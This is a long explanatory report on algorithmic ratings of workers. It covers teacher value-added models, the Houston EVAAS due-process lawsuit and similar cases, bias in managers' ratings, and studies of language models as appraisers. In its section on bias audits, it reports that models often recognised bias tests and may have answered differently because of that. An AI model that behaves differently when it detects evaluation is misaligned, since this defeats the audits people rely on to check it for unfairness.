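The most direct way to separate a teacher's effect on a score from that of the pupils is to assign classes by lottery. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded, did this in six American school districts. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) rated teachers in 2009–10 using value added, classroom observation and pupil surveys. For the following year, they randomly assigned classes among 1,181 teachers within the same school, grade and subject.

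If the ratings were right, a predicted difference of one unit between two teachers would produce a one-unit difference in their pupils' scores. The researchers measured a difference of 0.955 (95% confidence interval 0.714 to 1.196). Value added alone gave about 1.15, which was also statistically compatible with one. The result for English was less precise than that for maths.

Many pupils did not stay with the teacher the lottery assigned them. The share who did ranged from 27% in Memphis to 66% in Dallas. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the lottery's effect on pupils' scores by its effect on the rating of the teacher they actually had. For example, if the lottery assigned pupils a teacher rated 0.10 higher, but after the moves their actual teacher was rated only 0.03 higher on average, a gain of 0.03 in their scores would match the prediction. Ravitch (2013), in *A Review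 of the Latest Gates MET Study*, quotes a review by Rothstein which concluded that these moves had compromised the experiment. They certainly made it less precise. The correction is sound only if the lottery affected pupils' scores solely through their teacher's effectiveness.

The experiment also could not compare teachers in different schools, because nobody could randomly assign pupils to another school. This is a serious gap for a district like Houston, which used the same bands to rate teachers across schools.

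Kraft (2019), in *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies*, used the same lottery and found that teachers had large effects on how well pupils solved open-ended problems and how much effort they made in class, but that these effects were only weakly related to value added on state tests. A valid measure of a teacher's effect on one test can therefore be a poor measure of her teaching as a whole.

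### Accuracy for one teacher

A model can predict correctly for groups of teachers and still be badly wrong about many individuals. Kane's team sorted teachers into 20 groups of about 40, and pupils learned more in the groups with higher ratings. But some teachers in the bottom tenth produced larger gains than teachers with much better ratings, and the team warned anyone making high-stakes decisions that such errors occur.

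Errors in a single year's results can be large. In the district that Chetty studied, the correlation between the results of an elementary maths teacher's classes in consecutive years was 0.43. If the results follow a bell curve, only about 40% of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year will be there again the next, compared with 20% by chance alone. Some of the movement reflects real changes in teaching, but an employer that dismisses people after one bad year will dismiss many whose results would have improved without any help.

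Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated the risk of misclassification for the US Department of Education in 2010. They found that a typical system using three years of data would wrongly single out more than one in four truly average teachers for reward or sanction. It would also fail to identify a similar share of teachers who truly differ from the average by about three months of learning in maths. With one year of data, the error rates rose to about 35%.

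The American Statistical Association was similarly cautious in 2014. It advised that value-added scores should always come with a measure of their precision, and that they generally show correlation rather than causation. It also noted that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers. Teachers can matter even when their share is small. In Dana's example, they account for only about 2% of the variation, yet replacing a weak teacher with a strong one could raise a whole class's scores by 0.3 standard deviations. But the estimates are so noisy because almost everything that makes pupils' scores differ is outside the teacher's control.

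Chetty and his co-authors argue that a model with no forecast bias is unlikely to be systematically unfair to particular teachers, because the unfairness would have to cancel out almost exactly. Their argument is reasonable, but it covers only bias, so a teacher could still get a low score by chance, for example because three pupils were ill.

### Washington's IMPACT system

Washington DC introduced the IMPACT teacher evaluation system in 2009. It combined classroom observations with other measures, including value-added scores for the minority of teachers whose pupils took the relevant tests. Teachers it rated "minimally effective" two years in a row faced dismissal, and those with the highest ratings could earn large bonuses.

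Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just below the "effective" threshold with teachers just above it, who were otherwise much alike. The threat of dismissal increased voluntary departures by 11 percentage points. Those who stayed improved their next rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though some of that improvement could reflect teachers learning what observers wanted to see. But in later work with colleagues, Dee and Wyckoff found that pupils' maths scores rose by about 0.21 standard deviations when a low-rated teacher left and was replaced. This suggests that schools could use the ratings to find teachers whom they could, on average, replace with better ones.

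In December 2013 the district disclosed that a contractor's programming mistake had produced wrong ratings for 44 teachers. The district had already fired one of them because of the mistake. About half of the wrong ratings were too high and half too low, so the mistake would hardly have changed the average. A study of whether IMPACT raised test scores would not have detected it, and correcting it would not have changed the study's conclusion.

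### What happened when other states copied the idea

Federal grants and waivers encouraged most states to adopt similar systems. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) examined the reforms that 44 states and Washington DC introduced between 2009 and 2017. Because states started in different years, the researchers could compare changes in test scores between states that had already reformed and those that had not. They found no average effect on test scores, high-school graduation or college enrolment. In the version published in 2025, they ruled out gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations.

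This does not prove that the scores were invalid. Fewer than 1% of teachers received an unsatisfactory rating under the new systems, and bonuses were often small, so most states hardly acted on the results. Even a bolder policy might have achieved little. The working paper cites a simulation by Rothstein in which dismissing a fifth of second-year teachers raised student test scores by only 0.018. The reforms also cost $2 billion a year, by the researchers' rough estimate.

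The Hechinger Report described the results behind the average as very good in about six states and negative in another six. With so many states, chance would produce some apparent successes and failures, so this pattern needs a separately testable explanation. Taylor (2026), in *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules*, provides one for Tennessee. He compared teachers who still had to earn tenure through good ratings with slightly more experienced colleagues who already had it. The new evaluations raised both groups' value added by 0.024 standard deviations, and the tenure rule raised it by another 0.023 for those who had to meet it. He measured the gain with the same kind of test that decided tenure, so some of it may come from teaching to the test.

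Wyckoff favours teacher evaluation systems in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (2026). He points to gains in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, and blames poor implementation for failures elsewhere, including in Houston. He may be right, but a policy that works only in a few committed cities is a weak basis for a national rule. In *Teacher Accountability Reforms and the Supply and Quality of New Teachers* (2019), Kraft, Brunner and colleagues found that the reforms also reduced the number of newly licensed teachers and left more posts unfilled, particularly in schools that already struggled to recruit. However, the new teachers were less likely to come from unselective colleges.

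### How many states still require test-based ratings

Many states have since stopped requiring teacher evaluations to include an objective measure of pupils' progress. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research and advocacy group, counted 43 states with this requirement in 2015, including Washington DC, and 34 in 2019. NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation* page now lists 21 states and Washington DC without the requirement, which leaves 29 states with it.

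Evidence of "progress" need not come from state tests. Education Week (2017) reported that Connecticut, Nevada and Utah at one point required evidence of learning but prohibited using state test scores for it. According to NCTQ's *State of the States 2019* (2019), eight of the 34 states did not require their own test as the source. The other 26 did, down from 37 four years earlier. The number today is probably at most 29 and may be much lower. Districts can also use test-based ratings where the state does not require them. *Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025), a survey of all 50 states, found both EVAAS and other value-added models still in use.

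### Lessons for other jobs

Irene's employer makes no adjustments to her speed score, so a billing dispute counts the same as a simple change of address. This is like ranking teachers by their pupils' raw results. The research on teachers suggests that the right adjustment can remove most of this kind of bias, but that leaving out the most important factor can make a rating seriously misleading. That factor may be the type of call for a call centre worker, or the territory for a salesperson.

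Call centres can assign work at random more easily than schools can. If the routing software sent calls to agents at random for a month, differences between callers would largely even out across agents, and the employer could check whether its usual scores predict which agents do well. A warehouse could do the same with orders. An employer that could run such a test and has not done so has little excuse for basing dismissals on an unadjusted score.

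Random error is usually smaller in jobs that produce a lot of data, though it does not disappear. Suppose the marks for Irene's calls have a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 800 calls, the standard error of her quality average is 20 ÷ √800, or 0.7. If only 80 callers leave a rating and those ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of her customer average is 3.4. After weighting, these two errors alone give her total of 74.3 a standard error of about 0.8. She missed the bonus by 0.7 points, so by Houston's method her result would not be detectably different from the cut-off.

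That calculation treats the calls as independent, so it leaves out events that affect all of them. If the supplier raises its prices in March, every agent will get angrier callers, and averaging over more calls will not remove the effect. Comparing Irene with colleagues who took calls in the same month would help, as value-added models compare teachers within the same year.

The favourable findings about value-added scores apply least to appraisals that a language model writes. Economists could test value-added scores against pupils' later exam results and earnings. An employer that asks a chatbot to grade "leadership" usually has no such outcome to check the grade against, and may have only the manager's opinion. If the manager wrote the notes that the chatbot summarised, agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

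## Whether a secret score can be contested: the teacher lawsuits

A value-added model can work well on average and still be wrong about one teacher, so a teacher with a low score has good reason to check it. Teachers in Houston could not check their scores. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers and several teachers sued the school district over the scores, which it bought from SAS. The judge described the case as the first in his federal circuit about using a private company's algorithm to dismiss public school teachers.

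### How Houston used the scores

SAS treated its software and methods as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district did not verify or audit the scores, or hire anyone else to do so.

The district still let people's jobs depend on the scores. In 2012 it made "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it identified as ineffective by their value-added scores, and it evaluated principals partly on whether the district met its goal for "exiting" these teachers. The district missed that goal by a wide margin, with 20.3% of these teachers leaving in the first of three school years, 24.4% in the second and 25.0% in the third.

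The district denied dismissing anyone solely because of a low score. The union's president, Zeph Capo, identified 12 members whose contracts he said the district had ended for that reason. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings. The district confirmed that it had sent termination letters to four of the teachers, citing a lack of student progress or low value-added scores. It had also approved severance packages for dozens of others. This record was enough for the lawsuit to continue because the teachers wanted a court order against the policy rather than damages, so they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

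### Why nobody could check a score

The district gave teachers a general description of EVAAS, a list of the pupils linked to them, and the share of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. They could use the list to spot a pupil they had never taught. But they could not recalculate a score, because they had neither the equations nor the results of all the pupils across Texas that SAS compared theirs with. The district conceded that any attempt would fail. Jesse Rothstein, the teachers' expert, could not reproduce the scores either, although he had much more access to the code than a teacher would.

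A teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district explained in an FAQ that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone. The district would have to pay for the analysis again, and the new results could change every other teacher's report.

This happens because a value-added score is a comparison. Suppose a model compares four teachers with their own average. If a correction raises one teacher's result by 8 points, the average rises by 2, and the other three each fall 2 points relative to it. Among 3,000 teachers, the same correction would lower the others by less than 0.003 points, which would matter only to someone right at a cut-off. A larger error, such as wrong test results for a whole school, could affect many more teachers. The judge, Stephen Smith, was mainly concerned that a teacher could not be sure her own score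 was correct without the data behind everyone else's.

### The due process claim

The Fourteenth Amendment prohibits a state, including its public school districts, from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. A job counts as property only if the employee has a legal claim to keep it. Some Houston teachers had continuing contracts, which the district could end only for good cause. Others had fixed-term contracts, which protected them until the term ended. If Dana, the invented maths teacher, had a continuing contract, the district could not take away her job without a fair procedure.

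Under earlier decisions of the federal appeals court, a school that wants to dismiss a teacher must tell her the reasons in enough detail "to show any error that may exist", along with the names and testimony of the witnesses against her. It must then let her defend herself before an apparently impartial tribunal with some academic expertise. Texas law also gave her a hearing where she could question witnesses. But a hearing would not help Dana much if the case against her was a score of −2.01. She could question the official who recommended her dismissal, but he would not know how SAS had calculated the score either.

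The teachers relied most on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. There was no other evidence of drug use, and the samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted to test them independently. The controllers had information about the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. The appeals court still overturned their dismissals because they could not find out whether someone had mixed up, damaged or wrongly tested the samples.

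Smith agreed that the same rule applied in Houston, and thought the teachers had a stronger argument than the controllers in one respect. Drug tests use a widely accepted method to detect a physical substance, and another laboratory can repeat the test if the sample survives. EVAAS estimated something intangible by a method that experts disputed, and nobody outside SAS could repeat the calculation.

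The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor or ignore it. Smith did not believe an officer would feel free to ignore the number the district itself used to define an ineffective teacher. The district also argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point". But the district reported scores to two decimal places, and 0.01 could change a teacher's label.

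Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had used the right data, followed its own method and run software that worked properly. A teacher who confirmed all of this would still not know whether the score measured good teaching, which is a question of validity.

### Dropping the policy instead of publishing the formula

The district warned that the teachers' argument could put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its trade secrets. Smith agreed that the teachers had no right to do that, but said a vendor's secrets do not allow a public employer to violate its employees' rights. If an employer cannot give teachers a fair procedure while the method stays secret, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

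This leaves the employer to either find a vendor that lets teachers check their scores or stop dismissing teachers because of them. SAS could keep its code secret and still sell EVAAS for other purposes, such as deciding which schools need more help. A teacher who scored −2.01 would still not learn why, but the district could no longer use the score to end her contract.

### Why the other claims failed

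The teachers also argued that judging them by EVAAS at all was irrational. They said the scores were biased against teachers of certain classes, changed sharply from year to year, depended on the choice of model and test, and often did not match other measures of good teaching. To win on this claim, they had to show the policy had no rational connection with a legitimate goal. Rothstein made this very difficult by conceding that the scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. Smith held that even if every criticism was correct, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that achieve only a little.

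The teachers' vagueness claim was that they could not tell how to earn a better score. A rule on dismissal is too vague if it sets no real standard, but courts have accepted some very general standards. Smith cited the case of a professor whom Rutgers University had dismissed for failing to maintain "standards of sound scholarship and competent teaching". Houston's teachers knew roughly how the system worked and that they could lose their jobs over a low score. That was enough to defeat the claim, even if the scores were unfair or contained mistakes.

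In their equal-protection claim, the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their classroom observation ratings with the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the facts in dispute. If the teachers were right, an observation could not serve as an independent check on a score. But equal protection concerns how a government divides people into groups and treats them differently, and Smith did not see how adjusting observation ratings did that. Even if it did, the claim would fail because he had already found the use of EVAAS rational.

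### The settlement

In May 2017, Smith ruled on the district's request for summary judgment, which means winning without a trial because the facts leave nothing to decide. Smith refused it on the procedural due process claim, which could then go forward, and granted it on all the others. In *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020) first describe the decision as establishing a viable claim, but later write that the court found a violation. The first description is more exact, although Smith left little doubt about his view. Amrein-Beardsley was also an expert witness for the teachers.

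The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel with teachers to discuss its appraisal system. Capo said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor that could or would meet the court's standard. The agreement did not prohibit value-added scores that teachers could check.

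*Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it, so the settlement mainly limited what the district could do later. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

### Five other cases

Teachers elsewhere had already challenged similar ratings, with mixed results:

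| Case | Claim | Rating | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook (Florida, 2015) | Irrational and unequal treatment under the US Constitution | Test results in subjects, or from pupils, that the teacher did not teach | Teachers lost on appeal | Officials could rationally believe that teachers affect results across a school |
| Wagner (Tennessee, 2015) | Irrational and unequal treatment under the US Constitution | School-wide score for teachers of untested subjects | Judge dismissed the claims against all but one defendant | The policy was rational, even if unfair |
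| Trout (Tennessee, 2016) | Irrational and unequal treatment, and no meaningful review | Individual scores that affected bonuses | Judge dismissed the case | The bonuses had no constitutional protection, and the policy was rational |
| Lederman (New York, 2016) | Arbitrary rating under state law | Growth score of 1 out of 20 | Judge cancelled the score but did not rule on the whole system | Unexplained drop, evidence of bias and fixed shares of low ratings |
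| American Federation of Teachers (New Mexico, 2015) | Arbitrary and unfair system | Pupils' progress counted for up to 50% | Judge temporarily barred rewards and penalties | The system did not appear "objective and uniform", as state law required |

### Weak measures in federal court

Florida's model was designed for teachers of English and maths in certain grades, but state law required districts to evaluate all teachers partly on pupils' progress. An art teacher could therefore be scored on her pupils' English and maths results, or on the results of pupils she had never met. The trial judge wrote that he would be "hard-pressed to find anyone" who considered this fair, as Education Week reported, but he upheld it. The appeals court also upheld it in *Cook v. Bennett* (2015). It accepted that the model might be a "poor" way to improve teaching, but said officials could reasonably think that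 a good art teacher improves the whole school and that the model captures some of that improvement.

Theresa Wagner, who taught physical education in Nashville, lost a bonus in a similar way. Her school's overall score fell from 5 to 1 in a single year, and it made up 40% of her evaluation. Had her classroom observations still earned a 5, her average would have been:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

One teacher's overall rating fell from 5 to 3, although observers still rated her highly. In *Wagner v. Haslam*, Judge Aleta Trauger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee explained that a policy can be "rational" under constitutional law even if it is unfair, unsupported by evidence or counterproductive. She would have rejected a rating based on the test scores of students in Arizona or the results of the local baseball team. She also suggested that the teachers might have had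 a better case under Tennessee's own law, which seemed to require scores strongly related to the subject each teacher taught.

Mark Taylor's score was based on only 22 of his 142 pupils, according to Midpage's summary of *Trout v. Knox County Board* (2016). Education Week (2016) explained that most of his classes were advanced and did not take the state test. Taylor lost bonuses, as did Lisa Trout, who said the county had wrongly given her an individual score. They objected that the system labelled teachers above or below average at a confidence level of only 68%.

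Judge Harry Mattice answered that a civil trial requires only 51% certainty, so 68% must be rational. This misreads the 68%, which is how often a score falls within one standard error of a teacher's true effect, not the chance that a teacher labeled "below" is really below average. But his decision did not depend on this comparison. According to Chalkbeat's *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses* (2016), he considered the worries about imprecision "not unfounded" but did not think that judges could second-guess the legislature.

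### Two successes under state law

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade on Long Island. Her growth score fell from 14 out of 20 to 1 in a year, although the share of her pupils who met the state's standards hardly changed and was about twice the state average. She had no way to appeal the score within the education system, so she asked the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, to cancel it as arbitrary. The court decided the case, *Matter of Lederman v King*, in 2016.

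Lederman argued, among other things, that excellent pupils have little room to improve. The model had predicted a maths score of 399 for one child, who got 64 questions right and two wrong and scored 377. Because the child scored below the prediction, Lederman received 27 points out of 100 for that result.

She also objected that the state had fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, so seven per cent would be rated "ineffective" even if every pupil in New York made excellent progress. Justice Roger McDonough found this the most telling problem, because a teacher's label depended on her rank among other teachers rather than on how much her pupils had learned.

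The state replied that Lederman was confusing high achievement with growth, and that 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. It also found that 85 of the 100 teachers whose pupils were most like hers were rated effective or highly effective, compared with 84% of all teachers. This gives little sign of a general bias against teachers like Lederman, though McDonough thought the comparison lacked detail. The state's case was weaker on the fall in her score from 14 to 1, which it never properly explained, and her rating returned to "effective" the following year. McDonough cancelled the score but did not rule on the model, because New York had already suspended its use for employment decisions and introduced appeals.

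In New Mexico, the problem was how the state applied its system. *New Mexico Court Halts Schools' Use of Teacher Evaluation System* (Sawchuk, 2015) reports that Judge David Thomson compared it to a "Beta test" in which teachers bore the consequences of uneven application. *The Beginning of the End of VAM* (Thompson, 2015), by a critic of value-added models, recounts that one teacher with 160 pupils was rated on 73 of them, and that a single district used 63 different tests. The economist Thomas Kane, who had led the random-assignment experiment on teacher ratings, testified that he could estimate the average error rate but not the error for an individual teacher.

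Thomson's order barred the state from revoking licences for low ratings or giving merit raises for high ones, according to a news report that Big Education Ape (2015) reposted. The order was meant to last until a full trial, which had still not taken place two years later. Amrein-Beardsley reported then, in *New Mexico’s Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston’s Precedent-Setting Ruling*, that the state still could not attach consequences to the scores.

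### What Houston uses now

Texas took over Houston's schools in 2023 and appointed Mike Miles as superintendent. His first attempt at a new teacher evaluation system failed because the district had not followed a procedure in state law, according to Houston Landing's *Houston ISD releases new teacher rating system proposal as pay-for-performance plans loom*. In March 2025 the district's state-appointed board approved another, the Teacher Excellence System, for about 11,000 teachers. Community Impact (2025) reported that instruction counts for 45% of the evaluation, pupils' results for 35%, and planning and professionalism for 15%. Ratings from the 2025–26 school year help determine salaries for 2026–27.

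The district has set a target for the share of teachers at each of seven levels. Texas Scorecard's *Houston ISD board votes for new Teacher Excellence System* lists 3% as unsatisfactory and 12% at the level above, which together make about 1,650 teachers. McDonough criticised such fixed shares, though his ruling has no force in Texas. Fixed shares can also recreate part of the problem with EVAAS. If the district applies its targets strictly, correcting one teacher's result can push another into a lower level, and neither can fully check her rating without knowing how her colleagues scored.

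The system may not last in its present form. Menchaca reported on 4 December 2026 that the board was to consider Miles's resignation (*Houston ISD board to consider Mike Miles' resignation*).

### Weak scores and uncheckable scores

The Houston case is the clearest evidence that courts tolerate a weak measure more readily than one nobody can check. Smith considered the same scores, teachers and threat of dismissal under each claim. He let the district rely on a score that might be biased and unstable, but not on one that teachers could not verify. The other federal cases are weaker evidence because they concerned bonuses, raises and tenure rather than dismissals. Trout and Taylor also complained that they could not get the data behind their scores, but they lost because the Constitution did not protect their bonuses.

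State law can change the result. Lederman won mainly because her score was unreliable and the rating method was unsound, and New Mexico's teachers won their injunction because a statute required an objective and uniform system. A legislature that wants courts to examine a rating's quality can therefore write that into law. Without such a law, an employer could satisfy Smith by publishing a bad formula. If Houston had ranked teachers by their pupils' raw test results, Dana could have checked her score easily, but the ranking would have been even less fair to teachers with struggling pupils.

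The due process argument could apply outside schools. Suppose Irene answers calls for a city government that can dismiss her only for good cause. The city deletes the recordings after 30 days and later dismisses her because the transcripts show missed identity checks. Like the controllers in *Banks*, she could argue that she had lost the only evidence that could prove the result wrong. She probably could not make this claim if she had only lost a bonus.

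An employee of a private electricity supplier has no constitutional claim, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts only governments. A union contract that replaces at-will employment with a just-cause rule can partly make up for this, because the employer may have to justify the score to an arbitrator. In the EU, the employee could use data-protection rights with or without such a contract.

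## Whether AI ratings are more accurate or fairer than managers' ratings

An employer that stops using an AI rating system usually goes back to managers' ratings. If Irene's employer switched off the software that rated her 74.3, a supervisor would listen to a few of her calls and choose a grade, which could also be wrong. It is therefore more useful to compare AI and managers' ratings of the same work than to show only that AI ratings contain errors.

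### How often two managers agree

One way to test managers' ratings is to have two supervisors rate the same employees separately. The correlation between their ratings is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and put the average at 0.65, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that when one supervisor puts an employee in the bottom fifth, the other does the same slightly more than half the time, compared with 20% by chance.

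Supervisors agree less when they rate employees for administrative purposes than when they rate them for researchers. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) estimated that the correlation between two supervisors' ratings was 0.61 for ratings that researchers collected and 0.45 for administrative ratings. At 0.45, if one supervisor rated an employee in the bottom fifth, a second would do the same only about 40% of the time.

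Much of the disagreement comes from raters' personal habits, such as giving everyone high marks. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, studied two groups of more than 2,000 managers each. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated every manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that raters' habits accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one group and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

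These ratings were meant to help managers develop, so the percentages may differ for ratings that determine pay. Some disagreement may also be legitimate. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may have different but equally valid views of someone's work. But that would not justify giving Irene a lower grade because she happened to get the stricter of two supervisors.

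### Race and gender gaps in managers' ratings

McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A reexamination of Black-White mean differences in work performance*, found that white workers scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black workers on measures of job performance across many American studies. The gap is modest, but it can matter for workers near a cut-off for promotion or dismissal.

*Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) found very similar gaps between ethnic groups in objective measures, so the gap in managers' ratings is not proof of bias. Managers could still be unfair, because they may also affect objective results by deciding who gets the best sales territory or the most training.

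*A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) gives stronger evidence that the rater's race matters. It found that white raters gave higher ratings to white workers, and Black raters to Black workers. Differences in performance alone would not normally make the gap reverse depending on the rater's race. However, only 14 studies had data on Black raters, compared with 74 for white raters, and the research is more than 40 years old.

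The clearest evidence on gender is *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021), which uses records of 30,000 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Women got higher ratings than men for their performance but lower ratings for their potential. Somers, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that women's potential ratings were 8.3% lower and that women were 14% less likely to be promoted. The potential ratings explained 30–50% of the promotion gap, but they were poor forecasts, because women later outperformed men with the same potential rating.

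Many employers let managers see an employee's self-evaluation before choosing a rating. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of research by Iris Bohnet and colleagues, managers may lean towards the employee's own score, which would reward people who rate themselves generously.

### Where a language model beat human raters

The best direct comparison between a language model and human raters is Rilke and Sliwka's *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026), which used a task with a known right answer. In an earlier experiment, online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten on each page. Human raters saw a worker's result on one random page, knew that the average worker got 42.5% right, and estimated how the worker did on all 100 images. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information and instructions.

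The model's ratings closely followed a simple formula:

Rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

For a worker who gets three of ten images right, the formula gives 20.2 + 0.525 × 30, or about 36 percent. This is a better estimate than 30 percent because an extreme result is often partly luck, as with value-added scores.

Human raters also gave such a worker about 36 on average, but individual raters differed widely. When the raters knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus, they raised it by about 10 points. The model's ratings did not change. Its average error was 8.9 points smaller than the human raters' when no bonus depended on the rating and 12.6 points smaller when one did.

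This is good evidence that software can combine numbers more consistently and less leniently than people do. But the formula reproduces the model's ratings almost exactly, so a spreadsheet would have done just as well. Rilke and Sliwka also tested only GPT-5-mini, a small model now well behind the best ones.

The advantage largely disappeared when the model had no clear standard. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. On an ordinary five-point scale, it gave about 60% of them the middle grade. When asked to sort them into five equal groups, it gave only 0.2% the lowest grade instead of 20%, or 0.8% when it rated five executives at a time. Human managers also avoid low grades, and the model may have learned to do so from what people write about performance.

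The model did better with job applications of five quality levels. When it rated five applications at a time and was told to use each grade equally, it gave each grade to close to 20% of them. But GPT-5-mini had also written the applications, which may have made the differences unusually easy for it to recognise. An employer that uses a chatbot to compare staff might get more varied grades by having it rate several people at once, although each person's grade could then depend on who else was in the group.

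### Agreement with experts

Many qualities that employers want to rate have no objectively correct score, so researchers compare language models' ratings with experts' ratings. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) tested a language model's ratings of conflict resolution and project management in recorded conversations. Two human experts agreed moderately, at 0.45 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. It could therefore plausibly replace one expert on these exercises, but it may not rate a year of real work equally well.

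Teaching is a harder test because researchers can also look at what pupils learned. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons, then compared the results with trained observers' ratings and the teachers' value-added scores. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Models that agreed more with the observers were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and some ranked those classes lower.

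Combining several models' ratings did not improve their match with pupils' progress, and often worsened it. This suggests that the models made the same mistakes about what counts as good teaching, so an employer should not treat agreement between two chatbots as independent confirmation. Models designed to reason at greater length did no better than similar models that were not.

The comparison with the observers was somewhat unfair, since they watched videos of the lessons while the models read only part of the transcripts. Value-added scores are also noisy. Some of the models were from the GPT-3.5 generation, so newer ones might do better. But a transcript doesn't show when a pupil looks confused, so even a better model would lack that information. Similarly, a supervisor who works beside an employee every day has information that a chatbot lacks.

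### Repeated runs and new versions

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged the quality of AI-generated answers. When researchers repeated the test unchanged, the average score moved by only about a point, but 21.2% of the individual results changed. If appraisals varied as much, about one employee in five could receive a different result if the appraisal were repeated, even though the average stayed stable.

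Averaging several runs of a model makes a score more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the newest, grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English several times each. Repeated grades from the same model were fairly consistent, but on a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

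Every version change that Sunkavalli tested also changed how strict the grading was, by up to 133 points. If an update made Irene's software stricter by the same proportion, her quality score would fall by 13.3 points and her total by half as much, from 74.3 to about 67.6, without any change in her work.

An employer can reduce this risk by having people grade a small sample of work and adjusting the model's scores to match. It can also run the same sample through each new version of the model. Sunkavalli found that repeating the grading of just 20 essays detected four of the five changes. But an employer may be unable to repeat an old rating if the vendor has withdrawn the model, as happened with one of the 12 models during the study.

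### Names, gender and writing style

Researchers often test for bias by changing only the name on an otherwise identical document. Most of these experiments concern hiring, and their results conflict. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave Japanese résumés significantly higher scores when they had female names. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test with about 361,000 invented résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Knowledge at Wharton reports another test in which models rated women and people of colour above white men.

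A larger set of tests found no clear effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Their method did detect differences that they had planted, so it could find at least some bias. However, the models almost always recognised obvious bias tests and may have answered differently because of that. The order of the candidates also affected the answers as much as any demographic difference did, which is a problem for an employer that asks a chatbot to rank its staff.

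A person's language can reveal their background even when their name is removed. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans but associated African American dialect with very negative traits. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generally gave lower scores to anonymised interview transcripts from India than to those from the UK. Both models are old, and the interviews may have differed in quality, so that result is only suggestive.

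*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found a clearer effect for non-native writing. All six models and the human raters rated it lower than native writing, and both groups marked it down most for fluency. Irene's manager and a chatbot might therefore misjudge her in the same way if they judged her work by her written reports.

For other tasks, confidence may matter more than native style. *Style over Substance* (2026) describes a test in which models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared differently worded versions of scientific papers. When the versions were equally confident, it usually made little difference whether the wording was native or non-native. But every model preferred confident non-native wording to hesitant native wording. In an appraisal, "I reduced complaints" might therefore earn a better rating than "I think I helped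 to reduce complaints", even if the second statement is more honest.

### Accents and speech impairments

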